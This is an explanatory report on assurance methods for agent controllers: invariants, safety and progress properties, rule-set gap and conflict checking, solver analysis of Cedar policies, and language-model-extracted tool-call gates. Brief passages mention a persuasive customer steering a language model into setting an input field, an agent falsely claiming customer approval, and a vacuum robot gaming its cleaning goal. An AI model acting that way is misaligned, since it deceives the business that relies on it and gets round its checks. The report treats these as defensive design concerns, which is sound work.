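# Assurance methods for rule-based and adaptive controllers in autonomous AI agents

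## What a controller is and what it means to assure one

A controller is the part of an autonomous agent that turns what the agent observes into what it does. A thermostat has a small one, which reads the temperature and switches a heater. An autopilot has a larger one, as does office software in which a language model (a neural network trained to continue text) reads an email and changes a database record. To assure a controller is to gather evidence that it behaves as specified in the situations it is intended for. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, similarly describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain.

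A controller usually acts repeatedly. Each action changes the environment, which is everything the controller acts on (control engineers call it the plant), and the changed environment produces the next observation. Controller and environment together form a closed loop. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of an online companion to a control textbook, describes the benefits and risks of this feedback. Feedback can keep a system working when its parameters drift, because the controller corrects the error it measures, but badly designed feedback can make a stable system unstable. Reading a controller in isolation is therefore not enough to judge it, because the same rule may be harmless in one environment and dangerous in another.

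### Two small agents

This report uses a customer-service agent for an online shop as a running example. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, then replies, hands the case to an employee or issues a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out. One of its tools pays refunds. Its environment consists of the customer, the order database and the payment system, all of which respond to its actions. For example, a refund changes the balance on the order, and a refusal often leads the customer to send another message.

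The other example is a mobile robot that drives towards a wall and must stop before hitting it. The robot cruises at 2 metres per second and measures its distance d to the wall ten times a second. After each measurement, its controller either holds the speed or brakes to a standstill. On a dry floor, the brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second. A robot that travels at speed v and brakes at rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so this one needs 1 metre. It also travels 0.2 metres between measurements. The designer therefore writes the rule "if d is below 1.2 metres, brake; otherwise hold the speed".

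### Fixed, adaptive and learned controllers

The braking rule is a fixed controller because its designer wrote it before the robot moved and nothing that happens on the floor will change it. Many fixed controllers are sets of such rules, each with a guard (the condition under which the rule applies) and an action. A program can search the set for gaps and contradictions. A controller is still fixed if it looks up its numbers in a table. For example, an engineer might add a moisture sensor and have the robot brake at 1.2 metres on dry tiles and 2.2 metres on wet ones. Bernhardsson and Åström call this gain scheduling in *Adaptive Control* and distinguish it from adaptation, which they describe as continuous adjustment.

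An adaptive controller changes its own parameters while it operates, using a formula, called the adaptation law, that the designer chose in advance. Bernhardsson and Åström draw it as an ordinary feedback loop plus a second loop that adjusts the controller's parameters. Suppose the robot keeps an estimate of its braking rate, starting at 2, and after every stop moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards the rate it has just measured. If water on the floor halves the true rate to 1, the estimate falls to 1.8 after one stop and 1.64 after two. The robot makes its first wet stop using the old estimate, then brakes earlier each time, though still not early enough. Control engineers developed adaptive control for systems whose dynamics are uncertain or change over time, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) recounts. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by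 a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, adaptive control is more tractable than open-ended learning because the designer states the form of the uncertainty, the update signal and the stability objective beforehand.

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data. It may have billions of parameters, and no designer chose each one or can say what it is for. Assurance depends heavily on whether training has ended. A frozen controller's parameters no longer change, so evidence gathered earlier still describes the same controller. (A frozen language model will still answer differently as a conversation grows, because the conversation is part of its input.) *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) argues that if a controller keeps learning, verification must either account for future changes in the learner or run again as the system changes. The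 FAA, the United States aviation regulator, separates "learned" from "learning" AI for this reason and wants distinct assurance methods for each. In a passage quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, it warns that learning AI may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety profile.

One agent can combine a frozen model, fixed rules and an adaptive threshold. In the customer-service agent, a frozen language model reads the conversation and proposes a tool call, such as a $50 refund. Fixed rules block the proposal if the parcel arrived more than 30 days ago or if the refund would exceed a ceiling. A separate program gives the request a fraud score between 0 and 1, and any request that scores above the adaptive threshold goes to a member of staff. The shop wants staff to see about 5 per cent of requests, so every evening the software subtracts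 5 per cent from the share they actually saw and adds half the result to the threshold. If they saw 9 per cent, a threshold of 0.70 becomes 0.72, and fewer requests reach them the next day.

The order of these parts matters for assurance because the language model only proposes, and the rules that run after it can stop a bad proposal. *Physical AI* contrasts this with a network that sets a robot's motor torques directly, which leaves little room for later correction.

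### Specifications, domains, counterexamples, invariants

A specification is a precise statement of what the controller must or must not do. "The refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid" qualifies, but "Treat customers fairly" does not, because two auditors could read the same transcript and disagree about whether the controller complied. Nobody knows how to write such a specification for the language model alone, but it may not be necessary. Seshia and colleagues recommend that engineers specify the end-to-end behaviour of the system instead. Their example is a vehicle that must keep a minimum distance from other objects. Neither that requirement nor the refund limit refers to a learned component.

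Every claim also needs an operating domain, the set of situations it covers. For the robot, this might be a dry, level floor and a start at least 1 metre from the wall. A system and its parts can have different domains, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) treats the operational domains of the overall system and its machine-learning component as separate things to define. For instance, the shop may sell to all of Europe, while its engineers have tried the language model only in English and German.

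A counterexample is a situation or run in which the specification fails. Suppose the refund rule only compares each refund with the price of the order. A customer who paid $80 asks for $50, receives it, and asks for $50 again. Both refunds pass the check, so the shop pays out $100 on an $80 order. When a verification tool finds that a specification does not hold, it typically returns a run like this, which is often more useful to the designer than the verdict alone.

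The repair uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Let P be the price and R the total refunded so far, and let the rule allow a new refund x only if R + x ≤ P. At the start R is 0, so R ≤ P. A blocked request leaves R unchanged, and an allowed one produces a new total that the rule has already checked is at most P. So R ≤ P holds after any number of requests, however the customer words them and whatever the language model proposes. This proof depends on keeping the running total R. Wayne's *Safety and Liveness* describes the general technique of recording the past in an extra variable, so that a claim about whole histories becomes a claim about single states.

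Finding the invariant can take some thought. For the robot, "d is not negative" looks like the obvious candidate, but a robot half a metre from the wall at full speed satisfies it and is about to crash. The designer needs the stronger condition d ≥ v²/(2b), that is, enough room left to stop. The rule holds the speed only from 1.2 metres or more, and 0.2 metres later at least 1 metre remains, which is just enough. During braking, the distance left and the distance needed shrink at the same rate, so the condition survives. At worst the robot arrives at the wall with zero speed. (A sensible designer adds a margin.)

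### Safety, progress and stability

The refund ceiling and the wall are both safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Liveness properties, also called progress properties, require that something good eventually happens, such as an answer to every customer. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the difference exact. A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. A progress property has no such point, because however long a customer has waited, the answer could still come. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, because "every customer gets an answer within 24 hours" fails permanently once any customer has waited longer than that.

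Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property, in their sense of a set of permitted runs, is the combination of a safety property and a progress property. Designers need both, because an agent that refuses every refund or a robot that never leaves its charger is safe but makes no progress. In the customer-service agent, the two depend on different components. The rules alone enforce the ceiling, provided the language model has no other route to the money, but whether a customer with a valid claim gets paid depends on what the model proposes.

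In control engineering, a loop is stable, roughly, if small disturbances cause only small errors, and it settles if those errors also die away over time. Suppose the robot should park 0.5 metres from the wall. Once a second it measures its error e = d − 0.5 and drives for the next second at a speed of k times e, in reverse if e is negative. One second later the error is (1 − k)e. With k = 0.5, the error halves every second and the loop settles. With k = 2.5, each error is 1.5 times as large as the last and on the opposite side of the target, so the swings grow without limit. For loops too complicated for this arithmetic, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease proves that the loop settles.

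In theory, the loop also settles with k = 1.5. A robot that starts 1.7 metres from the wall has errors of 1.2, −0.6, 0.3, −0.15 and so on towards zero. But an error of −0.6 puts it 0.1 metres inside the wall. *Physical AI* warns more generally that a stable robot may pass through an obstacle on its way to the goal. A stability proof therefore cannot replace a safety proof, or vice versa.

### If the assumptions hold

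All of these arguments rested on facts about the environment. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the general form of such a theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For the robot, φ includes a braking rate of at least 2, an accurate distance sensor, a measurement every tenth of a second and a wall that doesn't move. If φ fails, the theorem is still true but no longer guarantees ψ. On the wet floor, where the braking rate is 1, the controller still does what its designer proved it would do, but the robot needs 2 metres to stop, starts to brake at 1.2 metres or less, and hits the wall at about 1.3 to 1.4 metres per second.

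The refund proof also relies on a hidden assumption that the software finishes recording one refund before it checks the next. If a customer opens two chats at once and both checks read R = 0, both payments of $50 go through. Writing down a model of the environment alongside the model of the system makes such assumptions explicit, which *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives as a reason to do it. Stronger assumptions make the proof easier but the guarantee narrower. If engineers assume almost nothing about the environment, however, Seshia and colleagues point out that the verification tool is likely to report so many failures that could never occur in practice that its output becomes useless.

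A controller can meet its specification under true assumptions and still be the wrong controller. Russell and colleagues separate verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"), and engineers usually call work on the second question validation. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can dump its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt indefinitely. The requirement should have been a clean floor. The adaptive fraud threshold has a similar flaw. When a wave of fraud arrives, more requests score high and staff see more than 5 per cent of all requests. The adaptation law then raises the threshold and meets its target, but more fraudulent requests skip human review when the shop needs it most. No prover can catch this, because nobody has written down what the shop really wants in a form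 that a program could compare with the specification. People have to find such errors by thinking through cases and watching what the agent does.

### What a proof, a test and a monitor deliver

Designers usually combine several kinds of evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a claim about the system holds in its operating domain.

A proof covers every run of a model, including runs that nobody thought of. Its weakness is that the machine may differ from the model. *Physical AI* notes that a proof in continuous time may not hold under slow sampling, communication delay or errors in the estimated state.

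A test runs the actual controller, or a simulation of it, in situations that somebody chose. One failure shows that the controller violates its specification, while passes, however many, raise confidence but prove nothing about untested situations. Unlike proofs, tests on the real machine can expose a false assumption. A single trial on a wet floor would have shown the designer the problem with the robot. Tests cannot refute a pure progress property, because no finite trace can show a violation, as *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) explains.

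A runtime monitor checks conditions while the agent operates. It covers only the current run, but that is the run that affects people nearby, and it can check assumptions as well as requirements. For example, the robot's monitor could compare the measured braking rate with the assumed value of 2 at every stop. An alarm helps only if it leaves enough time for something else to take over, such as a simpler, already verified fallback controller that might only move at walking pace. On the robot's first wet stop, a monitor that detects the slippery floor only through braking measurements would raise the alarm with about a metre to go, too late for even full braking to prevent the collision.

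## Finding gaps and contradictions in a rule set

Reading the rules alone can reveal many errors in a rule-based controller before the agent runs. These include gaps, where no rule matches a situation, and conflicts, where two rules require incompatible actions in the same situation. A rule set has coverage if it has no gaps and is consistent if it has no conflicts.

### Two queries

Both checks ask whether a formula is satisfiable, which means that some choice of values makes it true. Let D describe the operating domain and let G1 to Gn be the guards of the rules. A gap exists if this formula is satisfiable:

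D and not (G1 or G2 or ... or Gn)

Rules i and j conflict if their actions are incompatible and this formula is satisfiable:

D and Gi and Gj

Any values that satisfy a query give the designer a counterexample. A set of n rules needs one query to find gaps and at most n(n − 1)/2 queries to find conflicts between pairs of rules, so 100 rules need up to 4,950 conflict queries. The designer also has to declare which actions are incompatible. For example, the agent can approve a refund and send a receipt, but it can't approve and refuse the same request.

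Suppose the online shop gives its customer-service agent three refund rules:

1. If the customer is verified and the amount is at most $100, approve.
2. If the customer is verified and the amount is from $100 to $500, escalate to staff.
3. If the customer is not verified, refuse.

A request falls in a gap if it matches none of the three rules. It must come from a verified customer, because rule 3 covers unverified ones. It must also be for more than $500, because rule 1 covers amounts up to $100 and rule 2 covers $100 to $500. For example, a verified customer's request for $501 matches no rule. Rules 1 and 2 conflict at exactly $100, where both apply and the agent must both approve the request and escalate it. Rule 3 cannot overlap with the others because no customer is both verified and unverified.

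The designer can remove the conflict by starting rule 2 "above $100". Starting it at $101 would open a new gap if the payment tool accepts cents, because $100.50 would match no rule. Whether that gap exists depends on whether D describes amounts in whole dollars or cents. The shop has to decide how to fill the gap above $500, since the query shows where a rule is missing but not what that rule should do.

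### Rules that have no effect

A rule never fires if "D and Gk" is unsatisfiable. For example, somebody might write a rule for amounts "below $100 and above $500" when they meant "or". A rule is redundant if deleting it changes no decision. For example, if the shop adds "verified and at most $50, approve", the new rule is redundant because rule 1 already covers every such request.

Shadowing depends on how the software picks among matching rules. Many systems try the rules in order and apply the first match. If an employee inserts "verified and at most $500, escalate" at the top of the list, rule 1 still matches small refunds but is never applied to them. In a first-match list, rule k is shadowed if its own guard is satisfiable but "D and Gk and not (G1 or ... or Gk−1)" is unsatisfiable.

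These rules cause no wrong decisions when first written, beyond failing to do what their author intended. They usually cause problems later. For example, if the shop lowers the limit in rule 1 to $20 but forgets the redundant rule, the agent will keep approving refunds of $50.

### What happens to a request in a gap

No rule covers the $501 request, so the outcome depends on the software's default. Under default-deny, the agent refuses anything that no rule allows. A verified customer with a broken $600 laptop gets a refusal that nobody at the shop decided on, and it looks like any other refusal in the log. Under default-allow, the agent pays. The shop then examines a $300 refund but pays a $3,000 one without examining it, which is the opposite of what rule 2 was meant to do.

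A wrong default can do more damage than a mistake in any one rule. In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) tested a prototype policy layer for agents on two collections of policies written by others. One governs what may run on Kubernetes, a system for managing software on clusters of machines, and the other consists of examples in the authorization language Cedar. The Cedar examples exposed a default-allow assumption in the prototype that would have inverted every authorization policy.

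Default-deny is the usual choice for permissions, but it does not suit every controller, because doing nothing is a safe default only if the environment stays safe when the agent does nothing. In the robot's braking rule, "otherwise hold the speed" is a default. If the sensor returns no reading, the test "below 1.2 metres" fails and the robot keeps driving towards the wall.

A default rule also prevents the coverage check from finding gaps. Its guard is "none of the above", so every case matches some rule and the gap query can no longer find one that doesn't. Designers can find forgotten cases by running the query on the explicit rules before adding the default. They can also make the default an escalation that leaves a distinctive entry in the log.

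### From tables to formal definitions

Builders of medical expert systems met these problems early. ONCOCIN advised physicians at a Stanford cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatment programmes, using rules to set drug doses and other parameters. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, argued that even hundreds of test runs rarely guarantee a fully debugged knowledge base, and built a program that examined the rules directly.

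The program grouped rules that set the same parameter in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one combination of drugs. For each group, it collected the conditions the rules used and made a table with a row for every combination of their values. It then entered each rule's conclusion in every row where the rule applied. An empty row suggested a missing rule. Two different conclusions in one row meant a conflict, and two identical ones meant a redundancy.

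One table of ONCOCIN rules covers the dose of the drug cytoxan in a combination called CVP. The dose depended on whether the blood counts were normal, whether this was the first chemotherapy cycle and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation, so the table has eight rows, one for each combination of conditions. Two rows had no rule, one had two rules that gave different doses, and one had a redundant pair of rules. Rules 80 and 76 also gave different doses in the first row, but the checking program did not report a conflict there because rule 76 was a default that ONCOCIN tried only after all normal rules had failed. For a missing case, the checking program could display a draft rule with the conditions filled in and the dose left blank for the expert.

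Suwa and colleagues ran the checker while the knowledge base was still growing, and it found missing rules that the oncologist had overlooked. The conflicts and redundancies it found generally came from rules that had the wrong context and were in the wrong table. They did not report how many errors it caught. The checker also raised false alarms, because a table of all combinations includes impossible ones, such as pregnant men, that only someone who knows the domain can rule out. One such combination led the team to notice that several yes/no parameters were really values of a single parameter.

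A table compares rules that set the same parameter, so it can miss a contradiction that arises through a chain of conclusions. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, gave an example with university students. Under one rule, anyone enrolled in a graduate course is a graduate student, and under another, anyone enrolled in an undergraduate course is an undergraduate. The rules therefore classify a student who takes one of each as both. To catch this, the designer must declare that nobody can be both, which makes the pair an impermissible set.

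Their four types of anomaly make the earlier vocabulary precise for rules that feed into one another:

- Redundancy means that removing a rule, or part of one, changes no final conclusion for any permissible input.
- Ambivalence means that some permissible input leads to an impermissible set of conclusions.
- Circularity means that rules can trigger one another in an endless loop.
- Deficiency means that some permissible input leads to no final conclusion.

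A typing error can produce a rule whose conclusion is never used. If a rule concludes PROFESOR and no other rule uses that spelling, the rule fires but its conclusion has no effect. Preece and colleagues insist that an anomaly is a symptom and may not be an error. A rule may look redundant because its author forgot a condition that would have distinguished it from another rule, in which case deleting it would be the wrong repair. Some designers also deliberately write a general rule as a fallback for a specific one. A tool should still warn them, because the fallback depends on the order in which a particular program tries the rules.

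Engineers of safety-critical software applied similar checks to requirements. In the SCR (Software Cost Reduction) notation, engineers write requirements as tables. A table might give an output's value for each system mode and condition. The conditions in each row should together cover all cases and never overlap. *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, by Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, describes automatic checks for missing cases, type errors, circular definitions and nondeterminism, which here means that the tables permit more than one result.

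The argument for automating this work rested partly on cost. *Tools for constructing requirements specifications* (Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues, 2005) reports that manual inspection of the tables for the shutdown system of the Darlington nuclear plant cost millions of dollars. Human reviewers also missed errors in the requirements for the A-7, a US Navy attack aircraft, which two independent teams had inspected before a mechanized analysis found more errors in 1996. In another trial, engineers at Rockwell-Collins found 24 errors in the specification of an example flight guidance system. They found a third while writing the tables, a third by running the consistency checker and a third by simulating the specification.

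Related work examined TCAS II, the system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its requirements describe a hierarchy of states and the conditions for moving between them. *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements* defines such requirements as complete if they specify a response to every possible input and input sequence, and as consistent if they contain no conflicting requirements or undesired nondeterminism. The analysis reduces to checking whether large Boolean expressions are tautologies, meaning true for all values of their variables. This is equivalent to the gap query, since "D and not (G1 or ... or Gn)" is unsatisfiable exactly when "if D, then G1 or ... or Gn" is always true.

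Early tools of this kind handled numerical comparisons poorly. A tool that treats each comparison as an independent yes/no condition may report a problem that occurs when x − y is above 1,200 and x is at most 1,200 + y. No aircraft can meet both conditions. When most reports are false, engineers spend their time sifting through them, and the true errors become harder to find.

### Solvers instead of rows

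The cytoxan table had three conditions and eight rows. Each further yes/no condition doubles the number of rows, so 20 conditions give 1,048,576. A computer can still fill in that table, but no expert can read it, and at 60 conditions the table is too large even for a computer. Amounts of money and distances add rows faster because they have far more than two values. The ONCOCIN program handled numbers by using one row for each value that a rule mentioned and one row for all other values. This works for values such as "cycle 1" but needs more care when ranges overlap.

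An SMT solver answers the same question without listing the rows. It combines a search over true and false values with a procedure for arithmetic. In the gap query for the refund rules, the solver first treats "at most $100", "at least $100" and "at most $500" as three unrelated true/false conditions. The customer must be verified, so "at most $100" must be false. Either "at least $100" or "at most $500" must also be false.

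Suppose the solver first tries making both "at least $100" and "at most $500" false. The arithmetic procedure finds that no amount is both below $100 and above $500, so the solver records that the two conditions cannot both be false and never tries that combination again. It then makes "at least $100" true and keeps "at most $500" false. The arithmetic procedure finds that this is possible and returns an amount, such as $501.

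A tool without arithmetic would have stopped at the first attempt and reported an impossible case. Recording facts like this one also makes the solver fast. In a table with 20 conditions, ruling out one combination of two of them removes a quarter of the table, or 262,144 rows, in one step. The running time is still exponential in the worst case, and a solver can run for hours on some formulas. Rule sets written by people are often much easier, since each rule usually mentions only a few conditions.

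### Checking permissions in Cedar

Cedar is an authorization language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), designed so that a solver can analyse every policy. Developers use it to state who may do what to which resource. This suits agents that use tools, because each tool call is a request to perform an action on a resource, such as an order. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) use Cedar this way at a checkpoint between agents and the systems their tools reach.

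Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids requests. The software allows a request if at least one permit policy matches and no forbid policy does, a rule called deny-overrides. It denies all other requests. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) proved these properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They also ran the Lean model and the production code on random inputs and compared the results, which helped uncover nearly two dozen bugs over the life of the project.

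Cedar gives every request exactly one answer, so the two basic queries find no gaps or unresolved conflicts in a Cedar policy set, even if its author overlooked many cases. The useful queries compare sets of requests, such as A(P), the set of requests that a policy set P allows.

- Inclusion: A(P) lies within A(Q) if no request exists that P allows and Q denies.
- Equivalence: P and Q allow the same requests if inclusion holds in both directions.
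- Emptiness: A(P) is empty if no request exists that P allows.
- Shadowing: a permit has no effect if another permit already allows everything it allows.

A permit also has no effect if a forbid denies everything it would allow. The toolkit described in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* reports these cases, as well as shadowed permits, conditions that can never hold, and policy sets that deny every request for some kind of action.

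Inclusion is the most valuable query for the shop. A manager can write a second policy that sets limits, such as "refunds only to verified customers and only up to $500". If the inclusion check succeeds, every refund that the working rules allow is within those limits. This holds whatever the language model proposes, and regardless of how many working rules there are or how they interact.

To answer such a question, software translates the policies into a formula in which the request and the stored data are unknowns. A solver then looks for values that make one policy set allow the request and the other deny it. Cutler and colleagues designed the translation to be sound, meaning that a reported equivalence holds for every request; complete, meaning that every reported difference can occur; and decidable, meaning that a procedure exists that always reaches an answer. In their examples, translating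 and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

Completeness was hard to achieve because Cedar lets teams contain other teams. Suppose a policy applies only if team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. Real team structures have no such loops, so the policy never applies, but a solver can produce a loop unless it is given a constraint that no team contains itself. Imposing that constraint on all possible teams would make the problem undecidable, so Cutler and colleagues impose it only on the finite number of teams and other items that the policy's expressions refer to. This is enough because the policy's result cannot depend on anything else.

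These checks require a restricted language. Cedar has no general loops, and its policies cannot change any data. How limiting a restriction is depends on what people need to express. Chernov took 49 production policies for Kubernetes and found that simple comparisons between a field and a value could express only 3 of them. Real policies often require something of every item in a list, for example that each program come from an approved source. Adding rules of that form raised the number to 28. Other policies needed totals or general text patterns, which still could not be expressed. A team that chooses an analysable language may therefore have to leave some of its rules in ordinary code, which these checks do not cover.

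### Floors, ceilings and a language model

Language models now write authorization policies, but a policy that reads well may still allow the wrong requests. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to decide whether to accept the policy. The system first builds a verification plan from the written requirements. The plan contains floors, which are sets of requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. A reviewer, either a person or another language model, approves the small pieces from which the system calculates the floors and ceilings. The plan then stays fixed while the model writes the policy.

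Each draft then goes through inclusion checks. If the draft allows a request outside a ceiling, the model gets that request and an instruction to tighten the policy. If the draft denies a request inside a floor, the instruction is to loosen the policy. In the running example, band members and the producer may download an album's tracks, except those under embargo. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy by hand, the solver returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track.

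The system produced a passing policy for all 221 tasks in the researchers' own benchmark, where each task came with a ready-made plan. On a fixed set of 100 tasks, a single attempt succeeded on 85 tasks without the plan and 84 with it. Repeated attempts with the verifier's ordinary messages raised this to 94, and the instructions to tighten or loosen brought it to 100.

Those numbers measure whether a model can write a policy that passes a given set of checks. To test whether the system chooses the right checks, Vatsa and colleagues used 200 cases with separately compiled reference policies. AutoCedar matched the reference in 178 cases, while the same model writing the policy directly matched it in 132. Three AutoCedar runs did not finish. The other 19 policies passed every check in their plans but were wrong because the plans did not fit the reference. In 17 of the 19, a floor required the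 policy to allow requests that the reference denies, so a correct policy would have failed verification.

About one verified policy in ten was therefore wrong, mostly by being too permissive. The rate could be higher in practice, because a language model wrote the requirements for these cases from structured specifications, which made them more explicit than real documents. Results were better for requirements from healthcare, education and conference management. Of 316 requests derived from those documents, the vocabulary that AutoCedar built could express 270, and its policies decided 268 of these correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided 109 correctly. Neither experiment shows how well people would catch a wrong floor, because participants in the human study judged only which finished policy handled a request better.

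### After every edit

Rule sets usually change after their designers have checked them. Staff add an exception, a regulator changes a limit, or the agent's software adjusts a threshold. Repeating every check is the simplest response and is often practical. When it isn't, the kind of edit determines how much checking is needed.

| Edit | What can newly go wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Add a rule | Conflicts, rules without effect | The new guard against the guards of rules with incompatible actions, then shadowing |
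| Delete a rule | Gaps | Whether the remaining rules cover the deleted guard |
| Change a guard or action | All of the above | The same as for a deletion followed by an addition |
| Extend the domain, for instance to a new type of order | Gaps and conflicts in the new situations | Both basic queries over the new part of the domain |
| Change the default or the order of precedence | Any decision that depended on it | The old rule set against the new one |

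The ONCOCIN checker could already limit a check to the groups of rules affected by a recent change. It produced the cytoxan table in such a run, after one rule was added and another deleted.

In deny-overrides systems, deletions need careful review because removing a forbid can grant access without a new permit. An edit meant to preserve permissions can also change them. AWS describes a photo-sharing application in which one long policy lets users see their own photos and everyone's public image files. A developer splits it into two permits and a forbid for private files. The new version is easier to read, but comparing it with the original shows that it allows less, because the forbid blocks owners from their own private photos. Removing the forbid and adding the exception for private files only to the second permit fixes the error.

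Some comparisons are hard even for short rules. A coding agent might have deny rules for files, with patterns such as `secrets/*.key`, where the asterisk is a wildcard that stands for any name. If someone deletes one of these rules, an operator needs to know whether the others still protect the same files. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *When Answering Is Administering*, proved that checking this takes polynomial time if the patterns use one kind of wildcard but is coNP-hard if they use two or more. Path rules in coding agents can use three. No known algorithm for a coNP-hard problem is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. An operator can avoid the problem by automatically accepting a deletion only if a single remaining pattern obviously covers the deleted one and sending the rest to a person, though this will sometimes delay a harmless edit.

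When an agent adjusts a threshold automatically, designers can often check the rules once for all future values. Let t be the shop's adaptive fraud threshold, above which requests go to staff. Suppose another rule automatically lets requests through if they score at most 0.70, which was the value of t when somebody wrote the rule. If t rises to 0.72, a request that scores 0.71 matches neither rule. If t falls to 0.68, a request that scores 0.69 matches both. An engineer can find both problems before the agent runs by giving the solver t as another unknown between 0 and 1. If the second rule instead reads "at most t", the two rules cover every score without overlapping, whatever the value of t, so the nightly adjustment needs no new check for gaps or contradictions.

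### Undefined conditions, wrong facts and wrong rules

The queries assume that every condition has a value. Suppose the service that verifies customers is down, so the customer's status is neither "verified" nor "unverified". If the software tests for the exact word "unverified", none of the three refund rules applies. The solver cannot find this gap if the designer has listed only those two values in D. If the designer adds "unknown" as a third value, the gap query returns this case.

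Cedar's authorizer ignores any policy whose evaluation ends in an error, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains. This is cautious when the policy is a permit, but ignoring a forbid can let through a request it was meant to block. Suppose a forbid blocks refunds with a fraud score above the limit, and a request arrives without a score. The missing score causes an error, so the authorizer ignores the forbid and any matching permit lets the refund through. Cedar's validator guards against such errors by requiring a policy to check that an optional value exists before using it. A developer might satisfy it with "forbid if a score exists and is above the limit", which avoids the error but still lets the unscored request through. The safe version is "forbid unless a score exists and is at most the limit".

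A correct rule still gives a wrong decision if it receives a wrong fact. If the payment system reports amounts in cents and the rules expect dollars, a $5 refund is read as $500 and goes to staff. If the language model fills in the field "verified" after reading the customer's message, a persuasive customer can change the rule's input without being able to change the rule itself. The facts that matter most should come from systems that the model cannot write to. Millstone and colleagues point out that Cedar's analysis assumes the schema accurately represents how tool calls become typed requests. If the translation leaves out a field that matters, the solver cannot detect problems that depend on that field.

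Even with correct facts, rules can be complete, consistent and wrong. For example, a rule set containing only "Approve every refund" or only "Refuse every refund" covers every request and has no second rule to conflict with. The queries in this section also examine one decision at a time, so they miss problems that develop over several steps, such as a case that passes back and forth between the agent and staff forever. A ceiling or a floor can expose a wrong rule if somebody wrote it from a separate understanding of what the shop wants. If the same person or model derives both the rule and the limit from the same misreading, the two will agree and the solver won't detect the error.

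## Rules that language models extract from written policies

Most organisations write their policies in prose for employees to read. A solver needs formal rules before it can search the online shop's refund policy for gaps, and language models increasingly translate the prose into those rules.

### From a sentence to a blocked call

A typical pipeline splits the document into clauses, has a language model propose candidate rules, checks the candidates, binds each one to the tools it governs, and enforces the survivors through a gate between the agent and its tools. Every step can introduce errors:

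- Splitting can separate a rule from its exception. If "Customers may return any item within 30 days" and "We do not take back opened software" land in different clauses, the result may be a rule that refunds opened software.
- Extraction can miss a clause, or reverse it so that the rule blocks what the policy allows.
- Checking can pass a rule that works mechanically but means something different from its sentence.
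- Binding can attach a rule to the wrong tools. A refund limit that guards only the card-refund tool does nothing about store credit.
- Enforcement needs facts. If an order has no delivery date on record, the gate must either block the refund or let it through, and the policy may not cover that case.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports how often some of these errors occur. The paper's compiler, also called NOMOS, turns a policy document into a gate for tool calls. The company that built the compiler released the results as a preprint and has published the compiled rules, but not the compiler.

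A NOMOS rule consists of a condition, the tools it guards and the policy sentence it comes from. The language model can only pick conditions from a list of 34 that a person wrote beforehand for three customer-service domains. A prohibition blocks a tool call while its condition holds, for example while a ticket is basic economy, and a precondition blocks a call until its condition holds, for example until the user has confirmed. When a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call and a prohibition lets it through.

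In an earlier version of NOMOS, the model wrote rules more freely and sometimes reversed them. Now the model can only complete the phrase "block when", and ordinary code determines the type of rule. Because the model's answers vary between runs, NOMOS extracts the rules five times and takes a majority vote. At runtime, the gate uses only facts from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent cannot satisfy a rule that requires approval just by claiming that the customer approved a payment.

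### Rules that cannot work

The test bed was τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. Its retail policy requires the agent to authenticate each user at the start by looking up their ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, until the user was authenticated, so no conversation could have got past the first step.

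NOMOS catches this with a table of the tools that can lift each block. If a rule guards one of those tools, the compiler removes the tool from the rule and keeps the rest. Its other structural checks are just as simple:

- A rule may read an argument that the tool lacks. For example, the model attached a rule about the list of items in an order to a tool that changes the delivery address, which takes no such list.
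- A condition may be one that nothing can satisfy. The airline domain has no authentication tool, so a rule that waits for authentication there would block its tools forever.
- A rule may use a wildcard to cover every tool. NOMOS rejects it if nothing narrows it to particular ones.
- A rule may demand the user's confirmation for tools that only read data, so that the agent would need approval to look up a flight's status.

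The compiler processed the airline and retail policies as follows. Repaired candidates stay in the pool, so the rows overlap.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five extractions | 79 | 53 |
| Rule blocks the tool that would lift the block | 0 | 4 |
| Confirmation demanded for reading | 5 | 0 |
| Argument the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| Condition nothing can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Unscoped wildcard | 11 | 2 |
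| All structural defects | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |
| Rejected by the majority vote | 3 | 1 |
| Duplicates merged | 42 | 45 |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |

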